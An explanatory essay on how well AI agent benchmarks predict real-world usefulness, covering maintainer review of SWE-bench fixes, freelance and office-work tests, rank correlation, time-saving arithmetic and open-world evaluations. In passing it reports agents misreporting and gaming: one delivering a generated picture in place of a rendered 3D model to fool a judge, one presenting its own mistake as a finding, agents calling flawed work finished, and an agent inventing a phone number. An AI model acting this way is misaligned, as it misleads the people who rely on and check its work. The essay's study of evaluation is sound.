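Predictive validity is how well a test's scores predict performance in actual use. For agents, the scores could predict three separate things: how users would rank the models, how often an agent succeeds in use, and whether it benefits the person using it.

A test can rank agents correctly without predicting how often they will succeed at real work. Suppose three agents score 90%, 80% and 70% on a test but complete only 30%, 20% and 10% of the jobs a company gives them. The order is the same, but each score is 60 percentage points too high. If checking the agents' work takes staff longer than doing the jobs themselves, the company is better off without even the best agent.

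### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified runs automatic tests on an agent's fix for a bug in an open-source project. In practice, a maintainer (a programmer responsible for the code) would also review the fix before adding it to the official version.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automatic test results with maintainers' judgments. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests, and decided whether they would merge each one. They were not told whether a person or a model had written it. The repairs covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

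The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted at the time, and approved only 68% of them. Since reviewers evidently disagree about good code, METR divides each model's approval rate by 68%. A model whose repairs the maintainers would merge on 34% of the tasks gets a score of 50% (34 ÷ 68).

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for disagreement among reviewers, roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged as they stood. Some were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

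Few of the repairs that failed the tests were valid. The maintainers looked at 31 of them, for 27 tasks, and found a valid repair for only one task.

The gap applies only to first submissions. Human programmers usually revise their code after getting comments. An agent could do the same, and some of the rejected repairs might have been accepted after a few more minutes of work, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The reviews also differed from normal ones in ways that could affect the result. The maintainers had no automatic checking tools, and they may have recognized some of the human repairs.

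The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

A closed test can adopt the maintainers' standard. FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, scores whether a repair is good enough to merge, using criteria that maintainers helped write. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) gives the best result in June 2026 as 13.4%, for Claude Opus 4.8, and concludes that 86.6% of AI-written changes fail, but that figure applies only to the hardest subset of tasks. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports November scores on version 2.0 of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini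 4 Carbon, at different effort settings. The two versions aren't comparable, so these scores don't measure five months of progress. They do suggest that part of the gap between test scores and real acceptance comes from what the grader checks, which test developers can change without leaving the closed environment.

### Freelance projects and office work

Other researchers have built tests from paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. In one, the client wants a new stone in the design of an engagement ring. In another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a voice recording. The projects took professionals an average of 29 hours (median 11.5), and the median cost was 200 dollars.

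The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges then decide whether its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent automated six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 95% confidence interval for 41.3% is about 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain the rise.

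Better models don't explain all of the increase in scores. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticized each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The original 2.5% therefore probably understated what the models of 2025 could do.

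OpenAI's GDPval covers more ordinary office work. Experts from 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or answering a question about a pension plan. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the model's work with a person's and choose the better one or call a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%.

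The percentages from these tests and from OSWorld describe different things:

| | OSWorld-Verified | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Short tasks on a desktop computer | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Mostly research and writing |
| Typical human time | About two minutes | 29 hours on average | 7 hours on average |
| Grader | A program that checks the end state | People who compare the work with a professional's | People who compare the work with a professional's |
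| Meaning of a 50% score | Half the tasks ended in the required state | A client would accept half the projects | Experts preferred the model's work, or saw no difference, half the time |

A model can win a GDPval comparison with work that still needs correcting, if the person's version was worse. The Remote Labor Index also requires work that a client would accept. Its projects are longer and depend on images, sound and 3D models, which agents handle less well than text.

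Neither test covers a whole job. The agent can find everything it needs in the brief and files or online, and it never has to ask the client a question. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to people or waiting to see results, such as improving a website's position in search engines. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness for delegating separate tasks, but not for replacing whole professions.

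They find the setting of a third test, APEX-Agents, more realistic. It is a closed environment with no web access, and the files for each banking, consulting or legal task sit among unrelated documents and half-finished projects. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, although the tasks take people only about two hours each.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* cites GDPval as a cautionary example because models reached the level of human experts on it within months, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. This is a fair objection to reading GDPval as a direct measure of automation, but it is weaker evidence that the scores were wrong, because companies can take years to adopt a tool that works.

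A single model's scores can vary widely between benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 got 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified but only 33.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, another controlled environment, and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. An employer can't use any of these scores to estimate a success rate for other work without knowing how similar that work is to the benchmark's tasks.

Task length doesn't reliably predict the difference between scores in closed environments and performance on real work. Agents did much worse on the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, but on the Remote Labor Index their success didn't fall on projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music as an example of a task that a skilled person does quickly but agents can't do, while agents can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

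### Whether the rankings agree

Even if a score is far too high for every model, it can still help someone choose between them. Researchers measure how well two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order and values near 0 mean no relation.

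An LLM judge can produce a good ranking even when its scores are too high. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its average acceptance rate on four older models matched the human rate of about 3%. When tested on two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. Its rank correlation with human verdicts was still 0.90.

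GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how an agent can fool a judge. The client wanted a realistic picture of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model but, instead of rendering it, delivered an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice the substitution, and current models are weak at operating 3D software.

In this example, two graders judged the same work. Agreement is harder to achieve when the tasks differ, even slightly. The data company Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval and compared scores on them with scores on the original public tasks:

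| Model | Original tasks | New tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Claude Fable 5 moved from fifth place to first, Grok 4.6 from first to third and Gemini 3.7 Flash from third to fifth. The squared differences sum to 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, so ρ = 1 − 144 ÷ 120 = −0.2. This means little by itself, because there are only five models and four of them scored within 1.5 points of each other on the original tasks. Claude Fable 5's rise is harder to dismiss. It may have happened because the other models had seen more material resembling the public tasks, but the scores alone can't confirm this. A company that sells data also has an interest in showing that public tests are no longer useful.

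The grading method can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 has about twice the automation rate of Claude Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often, but Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher, 1,800 points to 1,785, when a judge compared their work directly. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Opus 5.5 also leads on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a language model compares the results.

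Users don't necessarily want the model with the highest scores either. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, at half the price per token. Mowshowitz similarly uses Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks but prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. One writer's habits are weak evidence about users in general, but they illustrate why a single ranking may not match anybody's preferences, since the best choice depends on the job and the price.

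A direct test of whether closed benchmarks rank models in the same order as real work would give the same users several models for the same kind of work, then compare the order of their results with the benchmark's. It would need a good number of models, because with only five, a rank correlation has to be perfect to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

### An employer grades the work

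Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's staff tested six models on 11 tasks from their own regular work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The agents had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and the staff graded their work by the same standards as an employee's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision. As with partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, a model can meet a high share of the requirements and still finish very few jobs.

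Some of the missing requirements were the most important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who received that report would have had to find the mistake and repeat the experiment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the institute's graphics to work from, but it made a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

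A newer round of testing had the same result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability. A top general ranking was therefore not enough to predict acceptable work at this employer.

These results slightly understate what the models can do, because the staff removed basic charts from the test, a task that AI had mastered. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and the institute now partly automates that step. If an employer removes each task once agents can do it, only the tasks they fail will remain. The test is also small and covers the work of one organization with high standards for its publications.

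### Time saved and time lost

An agent that completes half its tasks may save its user time or waste it. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down the open-source developers who used them. This surprised METR's researchers, partly because the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The later finding that maintainers would reject many of the completed repairs makes the slowdown a little less surprising.

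A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a person needs t minutes to do a task alone, and b minutes to explain it to an agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the task from scratch whenever it fails, then

expected time with the agent = b + (1 − p) × t

If a person has to do the task whenever the agent fails, the agent saves time on average only when explaining the task and checking the result take less time than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the person would need to do the task alone. For a one-hour task and an agent that succeeds half the time, the limit is 30 minutes. With the same agent and the same score, the average time falls to 45 minutes if explaining and checking take 15 minutes, but rises to 70 if they take 40.

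The formula leaves out some benefits of using an agent. A failed attempt may still contain useful parts, and the person can do other work while the agent runs. The formula also assumes that the person notices every failure. This is optimistic, because Artificial Analysis found that agents usually reported flawed work as finished in its office tasks.

Mazeika and colleagues propose measuring savings by "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of a set of projects falls if the client uses the cheapest acceptable version of each, human or AI. Suppose people charge 100, 200 and 700 dollars for three projects, and an agent can do only the first, for 10 dollars. The automation rate is 33%, but the client saves only 90 dollars out of 1,000, so autoflation is 9%.

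This measure is closer to what a client cares about than a success rate is, but it is still too favorable to the agent. When the agent fails, the formula counts only the human price, leaving out the cost of the failed attempt and the time someone spent discovering the failure.

Developers also publish accounts from satisfied users. For the launch of Fable 5.2, an engineer at the software company Vercel said the model helped the team finish projects in days that had taken up weeks of its time with other models. Anthropic selected these accounts, so they show what is possible but don't establish what is typical. Franzen draws on them to suggest that companies could measure how long a change takes to get through review and how often a person has to redirect the agent, neither of which is measured by tests that score only the final result.

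### Why a score can be too low

The one-hour limit in the first Remote Labor Index runs is an example of a test that understates ability. Kapoor and colleagues identify three general reasons for this:

- **Incidental obstacles.** An agent that could do the task may fail because of a CAPTCHA, a limit on requests or a software crash. A person could clear the obstacle in a minute, but not across hundreds of test runs.
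- **Small budgets.** Some tasks are possible only with a great deal of computing time, which nobody can afford to repeat for a whole benchmark.
- **Averages.** A benchmark reports typical performance, while a government or company preparing for new capabilities also needs to know the best that agents can do.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini tested the limits of what agents can build by having Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. It took two weeks and cost about $20,000 in model use. The compiler could build the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a demanding test suite, but the code it produced ran less efficiently than code from the standard compiler, GCC, with GCC's optimizations turned off. Some readers saw months of expert work done in days, while others saw a poor compiler. Both views were reasonable, because the experiment was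 good evidence of what an agent could build but weaker evidence that the product was fit for use.

Human help can determine whether an agent succeeds. In another experiment, two coding agents tried to train the type of network used in language models to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed when working alone, producing solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it. A fully automatic benchmark would have recorded only the failures.

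### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose studying such cases systematically, as open-world evaluations. They classify a test by five features: whether it involves live users or services, would take a person days or weeks, has only a few tasks, allows people to help with incidental obstacles, and has evaluators read the logs closely instead of relying on one score. No single feature decides whether a test qualifies, so an experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game counts even though it ran in a sandbox.

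In their own first case, they had an agent write the iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They chose a simple breathing-exercise app because they were less interested in programming than in the steps around it, such as certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots and Apple's forms. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code and Apple's developer service. Setup took about eight hours of human work.

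The agent wrote the app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of these interventions happened because Apple's rules or the evaluators' safeguards required a person, or because the scaffold had crashed, and were unrelated to the agent's ability. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it had been given.

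Developing and submitting the app cost only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total. Nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, without being told to save money, the agent began handing these checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A pass-or-fail grade would not have shown this change or the invented phone number.

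It would also have missed the app's defects. The sound switch does nothing, and the App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so even real-world acceptance is a rough measure of quality.

One success doesn't show how reliable an agent is. By the Wilson formula, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate from 21% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat such tests exactly, and that the tests can't rank models because luck may matter more than the difference between two agents. Evaluators may also overlook events in long logs. When people help, it can be hard to tell how much the agent achieved by itself, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention.

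The evaluators had told the agent that it was being evaluated, which doesn't undermine the finding that it could publish an app. But they had also told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this made it more likely to invent the phone number instead of asking for one.

### A shop with real customers

Evaluators first tested shop agents in simulations and later in actual shops. In June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small automated store in Anthropic's office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the agent managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers over several weeks.

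The store lost a lot of money, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to poor planning, made-up information and excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and more locations, the agent fixed many of these problems and made a weekly profit. But *Wall Street Journal* staff, whose job in the experiment was to look for weaknesses, talked it into giving away stock. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a street-front store, where its duties include hiring employees.

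The profit doesn't show how much better the newer models were, because the models and the locations both changed between the first two phases. The giveaways are more informative about closed tests, because visitors to the real store tried to cheat the agent without being told to, while the simulated customers in τ-bench's shop have no reason to try unless their instructions call for it. Once real visitors have revealed a trick that works, test builders can write it into a simulated customer's role and try it on every later agent under the same conditions.
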